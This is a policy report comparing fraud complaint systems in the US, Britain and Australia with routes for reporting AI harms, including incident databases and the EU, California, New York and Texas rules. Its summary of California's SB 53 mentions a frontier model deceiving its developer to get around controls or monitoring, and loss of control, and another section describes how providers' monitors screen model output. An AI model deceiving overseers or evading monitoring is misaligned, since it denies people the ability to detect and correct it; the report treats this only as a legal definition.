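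The best evidence of a real improvement in Australia comes from a national survey, which doesn't depend on victims filing a report. About 596,600 people experienced a scam in the year to June 2025, about 80,000 fewer than the year before. More than half of that drop was in phishing. The survey suggests that fewer people were scammed, but it doesn't show how much money victims lost or why the number fell. Over the same period, phone companies were blocking scam calls and texts, and banks were introducing checks on the names of people receiving payments. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the centre's effect from the effects of these measures.

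Much of this applies to AI incidents. AI companies also have reasons to share reports only in confidence, and one person might complain to a provider, a deployer and a regulator. Duplicates could be even harder to find. Australia matches some reports by name and amount lost, but many AI harms involve no financial loss, and a single fault can affect many people in the same way.

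## When does a complaint lead to action?

Most fraud complaints produce no result that the person who filed them can see. The rest lead to one of four outcomes: the company named in the complaint replies, a bank freezes the money before the criminal can move it, investigators open a case, or the victim gets a refund, often years later. A reply requires a known company to contact, and a freeze requires the victim to report quickly. Investigators usually want many complaints about the same scheme before opening a case, and a refund has to come from someone whose money a court can reach.

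### A reply from the company

Of the three large American systems, only the CFPB's normally produces an answer, because the company has to respond within 15 days, or 60 if it needs longer. The company investigates the complaint itself and decides what, if anything, to do about it. If it misses the deadline, the CFPB's public database shows that the response was late. If a company doesn't take part in the process, the CFPB refers the complaint to another agency.

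Meyer counted 176 government complaint systems, and only the CFPB's gave companies a systematic way to reply. She credits that system with getting companies to return at least $93.5 million to complainants in 2024. She helped design it, so she is not a neutral judge, but the figure comes from the CFPB's annual report. Very few complaints end in a payment, and most are about credit reports, where people usually want a corrected record, so the average of about $29 per complaint means little.

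Scam victims have less to gain from a reply. The company that answers is usually the bank or payment service that carried the money, and the law generally doesn't require it to refund a payment the customer authorised. A company can also close a complaint with what the CFPB calls an administrative response if it shows that it can't act because the problem resulted from a fraud or scam.

### Seven complaints to three agencies

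GAO staff posed as scam victims to find out what victims hear back when they complain, for an audit that Bagdoyan and his colleagues published in 2025. The staff made seven payments, five by gift card and two by wire transfer, and invented a scam to explain each one. In five, the scammer had impersonated a government agency, charity, business or utility company. The other two involved a fake investment and a sweepstakes. One to three days after each payment, the staff reported the scam to the CFPB, the FBI and the FTC, filing 21 complaints in all.

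| Agency | Five gift card complaints | Two wire transfer complaints |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Forwarded one to the company but never sent the promised update; could not forward the other four, and passed them to Sentinel | Forwarded both; the money transfer company replied within 15 days but refunded neither |
| FBI | A notice on the website after filing, with no email or call | The same |
| FTC | Emails with advice, four of which said to contact the card issuer quickly | Emails that said to ask for a reversal, but warned that one was unlikely |

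Three of the 21 complaints reached a company, two of those got a reply, and none produced a refund. In one reply, the money transfer company said that the recipient had already collected the money. In the other, it said it had blocked the recipient from using its service again. The FTC's advice was not always relevant. It suggested that one gift card victim hang up on robocalls and choose new passwords, but did not mention contacting the card issuer.

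The staff also complained directly to the businesses. One card issuer asked for proof of purchase and then sent a cheque for the balance. Another froze the card, which kept the money from the scammer, and told the victim to contact the FTC for a refund. The FTC referred the victim back to the card company, and neither returned the money. A third issuer sent a thank-you email with some safety tips. The fourth, which received two of the complaints, only let the victims post them in a public forum for other customers, none of whom replied.

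These results are only illustrative, because the GAO did not choose a representative sample and seven cases would be far too few to estimate how often any agency helps. The test was also easier than real life in one respect, because the gift cards still had money on them when the staff complained, whereas real scammers usually spend it as fast as they can.

The test was harder in other respects, because the losses were between $350 and $1,000, which gave the FBI little reason to intervene, and because an invented scam has no other victims whose complaints an analyst could connect to it. The test is good evidence of the response someone with a small loss is likely to get, but it is almost no evidence of whether complaints help investigators. It also does not cover bank transfers or payment apps, because the banks would not open accounts for the invented customers and the apps blocked their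 payments.

### Freezing the money in time

IC3's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, asks banks to freeze money that victims have sent to criminals. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* explains how this works inside the United States. The victim asks their own bank to recall the transfer and files an IC3 complaint with the account details. If the complaint meets certain criteria, including a minimum amount, the team sends the details to a contact at the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. The team tells the local FBI office once the bank has answered.

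If the criminal has already moved the money to a second account, the team can request a freeze there too. For transfers abroad, it works with the Treasury's FinCEN unit and with foreign police.

The process works only if victims report quickly. The FBI told Bagdoyan and his colleagues that the recovery rate is 80% for transfers reported within 24 hours and zero for those reported at 72 hours. The FBI did not say how many cases these percentages cover, so they may be rough, but the pattern is plausible because a criminal can empty an account in minutes.

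The FBI gives these results for 2025. The international amount at stake is the total minus the domestic figure.

| | Incidents | Money at stake | Money frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers within the US | 3,574 | $833.0 million | $507.0 million | 61% |
| Transfers abroad | 326 | $331.0 million | $172.0 million | 52% |
| **Total** | **3,900** | **$1,163.9 million** | **$679.0 million** | **58%** |
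| Victims aged 60 and over (included above) | 642 | $65.4 million | $32.9 million | 50% |

The 58% that the FBI calls a success rate covers only the cases that the team took on, so it is far higher than a typical victim's chance of getting help. The 3,900 incidents are equivalent to about 0.4% of the complaints IC3 received in 2025, and the frozen money to about 3% of reported losses. The average incident involved about $298,000, while the average complaint reported a loss of $20,699. Freezing money is also not the same as returning it, although the FBI's sheet on domestic transfers calls the share frozen a "recovery rate".

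Older people benefit less than their losses would suggest. People aged 60 and over reported 37% of the losses in IC3's 2025 complaints, but accounted for only about 6% of the money at stake in the team's cases. One likely reason is that the process is designed for bank transfers, while more than half of the losses reported to IC3 involved cryptocurrency. Victims of long investment scams may also take months to realise anything is wrong.

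Ruth, the invented victim who wired $9,000 after a call in her grandson's voice, discovered the fraud the same evening. That would have been early enough for the team to act, but her loss could easily have been too small. The FBI still tells victims to file a complaint whatever the amount.

One victim's complaint can protect another. In March 2025, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property wired more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account, following instructions in an email that seemed to come from the title company. The team had the account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked with the city's bank, which found that the payment instructions were fraudulent and recalled the money.

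In August 2025, some home buyers lost more than $449,000 in a similar way. They told their bank, and their lawyers tried but failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers filed with IC3, the team contacted the receiving bank and learned that the full amount was still there and on hold. The FBI chose these examples to show the system at its best, but they do show that the team adds a contact who answers at the other bank and knowledge of which accounts earlier victims paid.

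Complaints can also stop payments before victims make them. The agents who run Operation Level Up use IC3 data to find and warn victims of investment scams. They reached 3,780 people in 2025 and stopped one from cashing out $750,000 of his retirement savings. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved $225.9 million, or about $60,000 per person. This estimate is much less certain than a count of frozen money, because nobody can know how much each person would otherwise have sent.

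### How investigators choose cases

The FBI field offices and other agencies that receive IC3's referrals decide for themselves whether to investigate. FBI officials told the GAO that the bureau has no fixed threshold for opening a case and no written policy on which complaints to investigate. The decision depends on the information in the complaint, its connection to other investigations and the resources available. Each field office also sets its own priorities.

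A small loss rarely leads to a federal investigation on its own. A specialist who had prosecuted scams told the auditors that federal agencies would generally not take a case worth less than hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even large cases can fail, because victims live in many places and investigators struggle to gather enough information for a prosecutor. Justice Department officials said their biggest difficulty was identifying the scammers.

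The GAO also reports an attempt to measure how often complaints end in arrests. In 2016, American police forces reported cybercrime arrests equal to 0.31% of the 298,728 complaints IC3 received, which implies about 926 arrests. Adjusting for unreported crimes lowers the percentage to 0.05%.

The 0.31% figure is a ratio of two totals. It does not give the chance that a complaint leads to an arrest, because the calculation does not trace any complaint to its outcome. Some of the arrests were for hacking and may have had nothing to do with scams, which would make the ratio too high for fraud. But 63% of eligible law enforcement agencies did not report their arrests to the FBI that year, which makes it too low.

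The ratio would also be low if the police were very effective, because one criminal can generate many complaints. Suppose ten people run a scheme that 5,000 victims report. If the police arrest all ten, they solve every complaint, but the ratio of arrests to complaints is only 0.2%. A better measure would be the share of complaints that belong to a solved case. Nobody can calculate it for scams, because the FBI does not record which of the resulting prosecutions were about scams.

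### What a few complaints can do

A small number of complaints can reveal a large scheme. In one case, 50 complaints to IC3 led the FBI to a foreign operation whose members posed as computer technicians and charged people $300 to $1,500 for useless repairs. Investigators found more than 14,000 victims and over $4 million in losses, and prosecutors charged several people. Most victims' losses were too small to interest a federal investigator on their own.

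This is why complaints can be worth filing even when very few of them lead to action. Suppose a scheme takes $300 from each victim and would go on to cheat 2,000 more people if nobody stopped it. If one more complaint has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the case that ends the scheme, its expected benefit to those people is:

2,000 × $300 / 1,000 = $600

That is a large benefit for a few minutes of someone's time, but the person who files will almost certainly see nothing happen. The benefit is smaller if the scammers restart under another name, or if investigators open the case after the scammers have taken most of the money.

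Complaints can also strengthen a case that is already open. In December 2025, Indian police working with the FBI raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people suspected of cheating more than 600 Americans. According to the FBI, complaints to IC3 had linked the network to $48.7 million in losses, and this encouraged the Indian authorities to pursue it. In San Diego, investigators used IC3 complaints to identify more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims of a network that targeted older people. Their losses totalled more than $40 million.

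In both cases, the average loss was around $80,000, compared with less than $300 in the fake repair scheme. The complaints helped justify an international investigation by showing how much harm the suspects had done, a contribution that the number of arrests does not measure.

The FBI and Indian police made about 175 arrests in joint operations in 2025. That year, IC3 received more than 80,000 complaints about the two types of scam these call centres mostly run, with losses above $2.9 billion. This comparison has the same flaws as the 0.31% ratio, but successful cases can still exist alongside a huge number of complaints that nobody has acted on. Complaints are worth collecting because they help investigators, but that does not justify never telling victims what happened.

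### Refunds from companies in the middle

The FTC sues companies and sometimes gets refunds for large groups of their customers. Once a case is over and the defendant has paid, the FTC works out who lost money and how to return it. This can take years, and victims often get back only part of their loss because the scammers have spent the rest. According to Bagdoyan and his colleagues, the FTC sent out $319 million in refunds in fiscal year 2024 and had more than 80 refund programmes running in January 2025. For comparison, people reported just over $12 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2024, although the refunds were mostly for older cases and also covered deceptive business practices.

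Victims have two other ways to recover money. A criminal court can order a convicted scammer to pay restitution, but the Justice Department says the chance of full recovery is very low. Victims can also petition for a share of money that the authorities have seized. In one case, a retailer noticed that scammers were telling people to buy its gift cards, so it froze the suspicious balances. The Justice Department then went to court to claim the frozen $3.9 million so that victims could apply for it.

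The retailer's case points to a way around the main obstacle in fraud enforcement, which is that scammers are often abroad, anonymous or broke. Their victims' money usually passes through a legitimate company with a known address and assets, and an American court can order that company to pay.

Two FTC settlements with money transfer companies show that action against businesses scammers use can make large sums available to victims, even when the scammers are not a party to the case. The settlements totalled $700 million, more than twice what the FTC refunded across all its programmes in 2024. Scammers around the world had used the companies' services to collect money from victims. The companies had also broken the law themselves. Among other violations, they had failed to follow rules against money laundering or to run an effective programme against fraud. Customers who had sent money to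 scammers during a set period could claim some or all of it back.

Complaints are well suited to cases against companies that carry payments to scammers. A victim who can't identify the scammer nearly always knows which company carried the payment. One complaint shows only that a criminal used the service once, but thousands can show that fraud was common and that the company should have noticed. Complaints made directly to the company are even stronger evidence, because it can't easily argue that nobody told it. Complaints also help establish who lost money and how much, which the FTC needs to know when it pays refunds.

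The approach works only if the company in the middle broke a legal duty, and carrying a scammer's payment does not automatically break one. It also leaves the scammers free to find another service. But for a victim whose scammer is in another country, such a settlement may be the only realistic chance of a refund.

### Britain's record

In England and Wales, one national service takes fraud reports from the public, but local police forces carry out most investigations. Action Fraud began taking over the recording of fraud from local forces in April 2011, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales technical annex*. The City of London Police, which leads on fraud nationally, ran both Action Fraud and the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which assessed reports and referred some of them to local forces. A report could therefore go uninvestigated because the bureau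 did not refer it or because the local force did not take it up.

In 2018, inspectors from HMICFRS, the official police inspectorate, visited 11 forces for *Fraud: Time to Choose*, published in 2019. The BBC's *Fraud victims let down by 'inconsistent policing'* reports that one force had closed 96% of the cases it received from the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau without further investigation. Inspectors found good evidence in some of these cases, including named suspects. Some forces were looking for reasons to drop fraud cases, and one officer said fraud was not a priority because it does not "bang, bleed or shout".

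The inspectors made 16 recommendations. More than two years later, they concluded in *A review of 'Fraud: Time to choose'* that "not enough has changed". According to HMICFRS's *Victims of fraud still receiving a poor service from police*, forces still had not followed a recommendation to publish their policies on investigating fraud, so victims had no way to know what to expect when they filed a report.

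Figures from one police force suggest that national referrals can become a minor source of cases. The Suffolk Police and Crime Commissioner's *Responding to Fraud* (2026) reports that investigations that began with a referral from the bureau fell from 359 in the year to June 2023 to 99 in the year to June 2025, while the force's total fraud investigations rose from 940 to 1,477. The share that came from national referrals fell from 38% to 7%. In the year to June 2025, calls to the local police led to three times as many investigations as national referrals did. Suffolk is only one force, and the figures do not show whether the bureau sent fewer cases or the force took up fewer of those it received.

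National figures on fraud outcomes are hard to interpret. A 2025 City of London Police performance report gives the national average "judicial outcome rate" as 19%. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) found that 7.3% of other crimes with a victim, such as theft and violence, led to a charge or court summons. It seems unlikely that reported fraud leads to charges more than twice as often. The 19% probably covers only cases that police forces had taken on, and it may count cautions as well as charges.

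Large cases also distort the trend. The City of London Police recorded 283% more judicial outcomes for its own fraud investigations in 2024/25 than in the year before, mainly because of two big investigations. This increase does not mean a new report was nearly four times as likely to lead to a charge.

Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud on December 4, 2025, and its first results are encouraging for victims who want to hear back. According to the City of London Police, more than 180,000 victims received an outcome between January and June 2026. The average time to review a report, decide whether to refer it and update the victim fell from 37 days to five. More than 10,600 people received specialist support, and nearly three-quarters of the victims surveyed said the help they got made them feel safer.

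However, an "outcome" here can be an explanation of why the police closed the case and some advice on avoiding fraud, which is better than no reply but is not an investigation. The results also come from the force that runs the service. The Home Office normally publishes official statistics on how fraud cases ended, using the same force's data, but it left them out of its July 2026 report while the force moved to the new system. For now, nobody outside the police can tell whether faster handling has led to more charges.

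Even five days would be too slow to freeze most stolen money if the FBI's timing figures apply in Britain. The City of London Police says it reviews many cases within 24 to 48 hours, so some victims' money may still be frozen in time.

Local forces may remain the weakest part of the system. *HMICFRS ‘extremely disappointed’ as forces fail to improve crime investigations* (Police Professional, 2026) reports that by September 2026 inspectors had assessed 13 forces under a new regime and rated none of them good at investigating crime. Those ratings cover all crime, but fraud is unlikely to be easier to investigate than most crimes. According to *HMICFRS updates PEEL inspection programme* (Jacques, 2026), inspectors will now also grade every force on its response to fraud. This should at least make it harder for a force to close nearly all its referrals unnoticed.

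A poor record of action can also reduce the number of future reports, leaving investigators with less information. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, cites a 2024 survey in which only about a third of businesses that had experienced fraud reported it outside the company, and 6% contacted law enforcement. Many doubted that reporting would make any difference. The firm thinks stories of Action Fraud reports going unanswered reinforced those doubts.

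Much of this should also apply to AI incidents. A few reports could reveal a fault that affects a very large number of people, so reports can be useful even if few of them lead to action. Getting a reply should often be easier than in fraud cases because the provider or deployer is usually a known company, but what an authority can do about an unsatisfactory reply depends on its legal powers. The 72-hour limit is specific to stolen money, but delay matters for AI too because a faulty system can keep harming people until somebody changes it or turns it off.

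## How are harms from AI reported today?

Most people who report harm from AI use services that agencies built for something else. Someone who pays a scammer with a cloned voice files a fraud complaint, and a customer who is angry with a chatbot company may write to the FTC. Public databases also collect AI incidents, but they depend heavily on press coverage. Some laws require companies to report the most serious events to a regulator. California and Texas have created complaint routes for the public, but those routes are narrow, and many ordinary harms don't fit any of these systems.

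### AI in fraud and consumer complaints

The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to give losses from AI-related scams, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The 22,364 complaints and $893.3 million in losses are a small part of IC3's totals:

- 22,364 / 1,008,597 = 2.2% of complaints
- $893.3 million / $20,877 million = 4.3% of losses

The average loss is about $39,900 for AI-related complaints, compared with $20,699 for all complaints. Most of this difference comes from the type of scam. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and outside investment fraud, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

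IC3 counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains any reference to AI, so the total measures how often people mention AI rather than how often criminals use it. A victim who never suspects that a voice or profile was fake won't mention AI, but a person who wrongly reports that a chatbot wrote a fluent email adds to the count. So, presumably, does a complaint about a fake trading site that promised profits from an "AI trading bot", even if no such bot existed.

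The FBI thinks many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved in the fraud they report. It points out that losses in investment complaints mentioning AI came to $632 million, while losses from all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't support it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers did not use AI. People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, a lower share than among all complainants. They may encounter AI less often or recognise it less often, and the data can't distinguish the two.

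The FBI's tables are also inconsistent. They count 22,364 AI-related complaints in total, but the breakdown by crime type adds up to only 13,496, which leaves 8,868 unexplained. Under the FBI's definitions, staff can apply the AI label only after they have chosen a crime type, so the breakdown should include every AI-related complaint. The count cannot show a trend yet, because IC3 did not use the label in 2023 or 2024.

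The FTC receives complaints about AI companies themselves. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints from Consumer Sentinel, obtained through a public records request, about companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Many are ordinary disputes in which subscribers wrote that they had paid for higher usage limits and still ran out, or that customer support never replied. One person reported that ChatGPT could still produce their name and school after they had cleared its memory.

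Other complaints describe distress. A parent who had been talking to ChatGPT after a son's funeral reported that its replies mentioned a joke about sexually assaulting a child. Another person reported uncontrollable shaking, trouble eating and a change of psychiatric medication after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model they had come to rely on. Some people were complaining about crypto services that they had confused with xAI.

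FedScoop could not verify the complaints, and the companies may not have caused the problems. The complaints are useful mainly for showing what people thought worth reporting, including some problems an engineer might not have predicted. The total of 200 is a poor measure of how common such problems are, because it covers only complaints about AI companies. A complaint about an insurer's algorithm or a shop's chatbot would be listed under the insurer's or the shop's name. An FTC spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using these complaints in an investigation.

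People found complaints about automated customer service at the CFPB by searching the published narratives for the word "human". The search worked because customers had wanted a human, whichever technology had failed them. A customer stuck in a loop often can't tell a chatbot from an older phone menu. In the complaint about 19 failed attempts, which Meyer dates to August 2025, the caller describes an automated phone system that misheard answers, hung up and transferred the call to the wrong place. That system may not have involved a chatbot, and a search for "chatbot" could easily have missed the complaint.

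### Databases that follow the news

Three public collections record AI incidents of every kind. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database or to the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor finds its cases in reputable news media.

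Sidhu and colleagues show that the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms to people, property or the environment, so its editors don't have to establish that the harm happened. The OECD monitor requires actual harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. AIAAIC covers a sudden event "that becomes public", which leaves out a harm that only the victim knows about.

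In practice, all three depend on published accounts, many of them news stories. The complaints about chatbots in Sentinel, for example, could not have reached the OECD monitor until FedScoop published some of them. Journalists tend to write about events that are new, dramatic or connected to a famous company. The first bank to lose millions to a deepfake makes the news, but the five-hundredth probably doesn't, and neither does a tenant whom screening software wrongly rejects. The databases therefore show what kinds of harm are possible but are a poor guide to how common each one is.

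Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, began work on it in 2018. He hoped that companies and governments would share their own incident data, and never meant the database to rely on the press. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that after eight years this sharing has not happened as he had hoped.

McGregor argues that liability discourages companies from documenting harm. A company that writes down how its product hurt someone creates a document that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand in court. He argues that this risk has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting. He also thinks it is politically much harder for governments to collect data that could make powerful companies liable than to collect data about security flaws. McGregor gives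 no direct evidence of what companies' lawyers advise, but the incentive is real, and it is strongest for the most serious incidents.

Companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". These private files may well be the largest record of AI harm. Fraud victims in Anderson's surveys complained to the seller or manufacturer at least ten times as often as to any government body. If people harmed by AI behave similarly, most of their complaints go to companies that have good reasons not to publish them.

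### What companies must report

Three laws require companies to report certain AI incidents to a government.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained AI models | Developers of frontier models |
| What they must report | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them |
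| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | |

The EU defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is fairly broad, since harm to one person can be enough, but it excludes near misses.

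California's definition is much narrower. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

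SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth item requires no harm, so in this one respect the Californian law covers more than the European one.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, whatever their revenue. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes the law as applying to companies that exceed that revenue and train models with at least 10^26 computing operations, but the revenue threshold applies only to large frontier developers.

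An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers replaced this with California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced the 72-hour reporting deadline and said the law would take effect on January 1, 2027.

It is less clear when Article 73 of the AI Act will have practical effect. An amendment to the act came into force on July 27, 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the amendment postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and access to public benefits, until December 2, 2027. The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

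Article 73 is outside Chapter III, so its starting date may not have moved. But Chapter III contains the rules for determining which systems are high-risk. Until those apply, it is unclear which providers of Annex III systems would have to report. The European Commission could settle this in the guidance on serious incidents that it planned for 2026, which the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists as forthcoming.

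Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind popular chatbots, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The Commission has published a template for these reports. The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. The office will receive serious incident reports about these systems too, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

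Whether these duties cover an incident can depend on chance. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was reportable under the act, but that future incidents may not be.

### What automated monitors miss

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers look for problems. Filters and classifiers check users' messages and the model's answers, slower and more thorough software reviews the conversations they flag, and other monitors periodically search stored logs. These tools can find a forbidden answer among millions, but they can't detect whether a user acted on a bad one.

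Most of the evidence that people notice what monitors miss comes from one study. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) examined records of incidents at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's GPT models through its cloud. The records run from June 2020 to February 2024 and include hundreds of thousands of incidents linked to generative AI. People reported 38.3% of these incidents, and automated monitors caught the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

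"People" here means both customers and Microsoft engineers, and the study does not separate them. The incidents were service faults such as outages, slow responses and failed installations. The researchers also read a smaller set of severe incidents closely. Half of these involved poor performance, 36% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% were what they call invalid inference, where the model produced a bad or unusable answer. None of these categories records whether anyone outside the company was harmed.

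The 38.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many AI harms the public would have to report. It may also be out of date, because better monitors could have reduced the share since early 2024. The researchers attribute it partly to the immaturity of the services (46% were still in development or preview) and to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of cloud service.

Software can easily measure whether a server responds, but it has more trouble judging whether an answer is good. In the study, users often identified and reported the bad answers. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher rate of false alarms than those for other services, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

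Reports from people were harder to handle. Many went to the wrong team and had to be transferred, which the researchers think helps explain why generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than others. Microsoft's customers and engineers are more technical than the general public, so a public reporting service would probably have more trouble getting reports to the right place.

### Routes open to the public

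California lets anyone report a critical safety incident. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally prepares for earthquakes and wildfires, runs an online portal for this, and its page Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* invites both frontier developers and members of the public to use it. The law requires the form to collect four things, according to the statutory text on CounselStack:

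- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved a developer's internal use of a frontier model

The form suits whistleblowers and outside researchers much better than ordinary users. An employee of an AI company could answer all four questions. A member of the public could answer the first and third, but would need to read the statute to answer the second and would rarely know the answer to the fourth.

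Reports to the office are confidential. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the copies sent to the governor and state legislators may have parts removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The office must instead publish totals without names. The first such summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so outsiders have no official count yet of how many people have used the portal. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that the state may also accept a federal reporting standard for companies in place of its own.

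Texas has passed two laws that provide for complaint pages run by the attorney general. The first, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, is about AI in state and local government and took effect in September 2025. A person can complain that an AI system unlawfully infringed their constitutional rights or damaged their livelihood, or that it caused "unlawful harm". The last term covers only cases where an AI system led to a decision about someone's access to a government service and the decision illegally harmed a member of a legally protected group, such as a racial minority.

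On paper, this is the strongest public route in the United States. The attorney general has to review each complaint and decide whether to go to court, and the person can ask the state's technology department for an explanation. Agencies and their suppliers must also report violations they discover themselves. By November 30 of every even-numbered year, starting in 2026, the attorney general must send the legislature a summary of the complaints and their outcomes.

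The second law applies mainly to private companies and took effect in January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a consumer's online complaint allows the attorney general to demand that a company provide information the person harmed rarely has, including what the AI system is for, what data it was trained on, its known limitations and how the company monitors it.

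Few complaints are likely to end in a penalty, though, because the law mostly prohibits intentional wrongs. For example, a company violates the ban on discrimination only if it meant to discriminate, and evidence that its system treats one group worse is not enough by itself to prove that. The company also has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and the person who complained can't sue under the law.

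It is less certain whether Texans can use the pages. Infonaligy's *TRAIGA Enforcement Starts September 1* (2026) gives September 1, 2026 as the opening date for the page under the second law. The company sells compliance services and published this a few months before that date, so it is evidence only of a plan to open the page.

In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to the national authority that supervises AI products if they have grounds to think someone has broken the act. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't guarantee an answer or a remedy. This right was due to apply from August 2, 2026, and the postponement of the high-risk rules does not cover it. The postponement does make the right less useful for now, because people can't complain about breaches of rules that don't yet apply. Until December 2027, complaints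 will mostly have to be about banned practices or duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

The United States has no comparable federal right. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define many terms, including AI accidents, failures, misuse and hazards, and set out a path to federal incident reporting. According to McGregor, it starts with voluntary reports. He welcomed the bill but expected a difficult political fight over definitions and thresholds.

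### Where three harms would go

Someone with a specific problem may find these routes less complete than they look in a list. Three invented cases illustrate this. Ruth, the grandmother from earlier sections, wired $9,000 to a caller who used a clone of her grandson's voice. Owen asked a popular chatbot what to do about a missed dose of heart medicine, followed its advice to take three times the usual amount, and spent two nights in hospital. Lena applied for disability support from her state, and software scored her as ineligible, but the rejection letter did not mention the software.

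| Route | Ruth's voice clone | Owen's medical advice | Lena's benefits denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, IC3 and CFPB | All three accept a complaint | The FTC accepts one; IC3 and the CFPB are a poor fit | A poor fit for all three |
| AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | She can submit it | He can submit it | She can submit it if she learns about the software |
| OECD monitor | Only if the press covers it | Only if the press covers it | Only if the press covers it |
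| California's SB 53 | Does not qualify | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| Texas complaint pages | She can complain, but a violation is unlikely | He can complain, but a violation is unlikely | The best fit, if she lives in Texas |
| EU AI Act | Probably no duty to report | The provider may have to report it | The provider may have to report it, probably from December 2027 |

Ruth can report to the most places because her case is also a fraud. If she files with IC3 and mentions AI, her complaint is counted among the 22,364 that mention AI. The FBI reports losses of over $5 million in 2025 from such "distress" scams, in which criminals imitate a relative in trouble. But no one has to tell the company that made the voice-cloning software, and the company has no duty to report the case if it finds out.

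Nobody in the United States has to record Owen's case as an AI incident under any of these laws. California's definition includes some bodily injuries, but Owen's doesn't qualify because bad advice is neither a stolen model nor a loss of control, and harm to one patient is far from a catastrophe. The Texas law would apply only if the company had intended the chatbot to encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes. The FTC would store his report without replying. His hospital would record an overdose but might not record the conversation that led to it.

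If Owen lived in the EU and the chatbot ran on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the provider might have to report serious harm to his health to the AI Office. The provider would first have to learn that he had fallen ill. Its monitors could have flagged the chatbot's answer, but probably only Owen, his family or his doctor could tell the provider what happened next.

Lena's case depends almost entirely on where she lives. In Texas, the attorney general would have to review her complaint, but could act on a claim of unlawful harm only if the decision had illegally harmed her as a member of a protected group. A mistake that hurt everyone equally would not qualify. CalMatters points out that California's SB 53 does not cover systems that governments use to score people and deny them services. In most other states, she could appeal the decision, but the appeal might succeed without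 anyone recording that software had made the error, so the next applicant would get the same score.

The EU would treat Lena's case most seriously, because eligibility for public benefits is one of the high-risk uses in Annex III and a breach of fundamental rights law counts as a serious incident. But the provider would have to discover the breach first, and a wrong rejection looks the same in the system's logs as a correct one. Lena also has to know that software was involved before she can complain about it. Texas law requires public agencies to post a notice when an AI system controls a decision like hers, so she is more likely to find out there than in a state that doesn't require notice.

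## What should a public AI incident reporting mechanism require?

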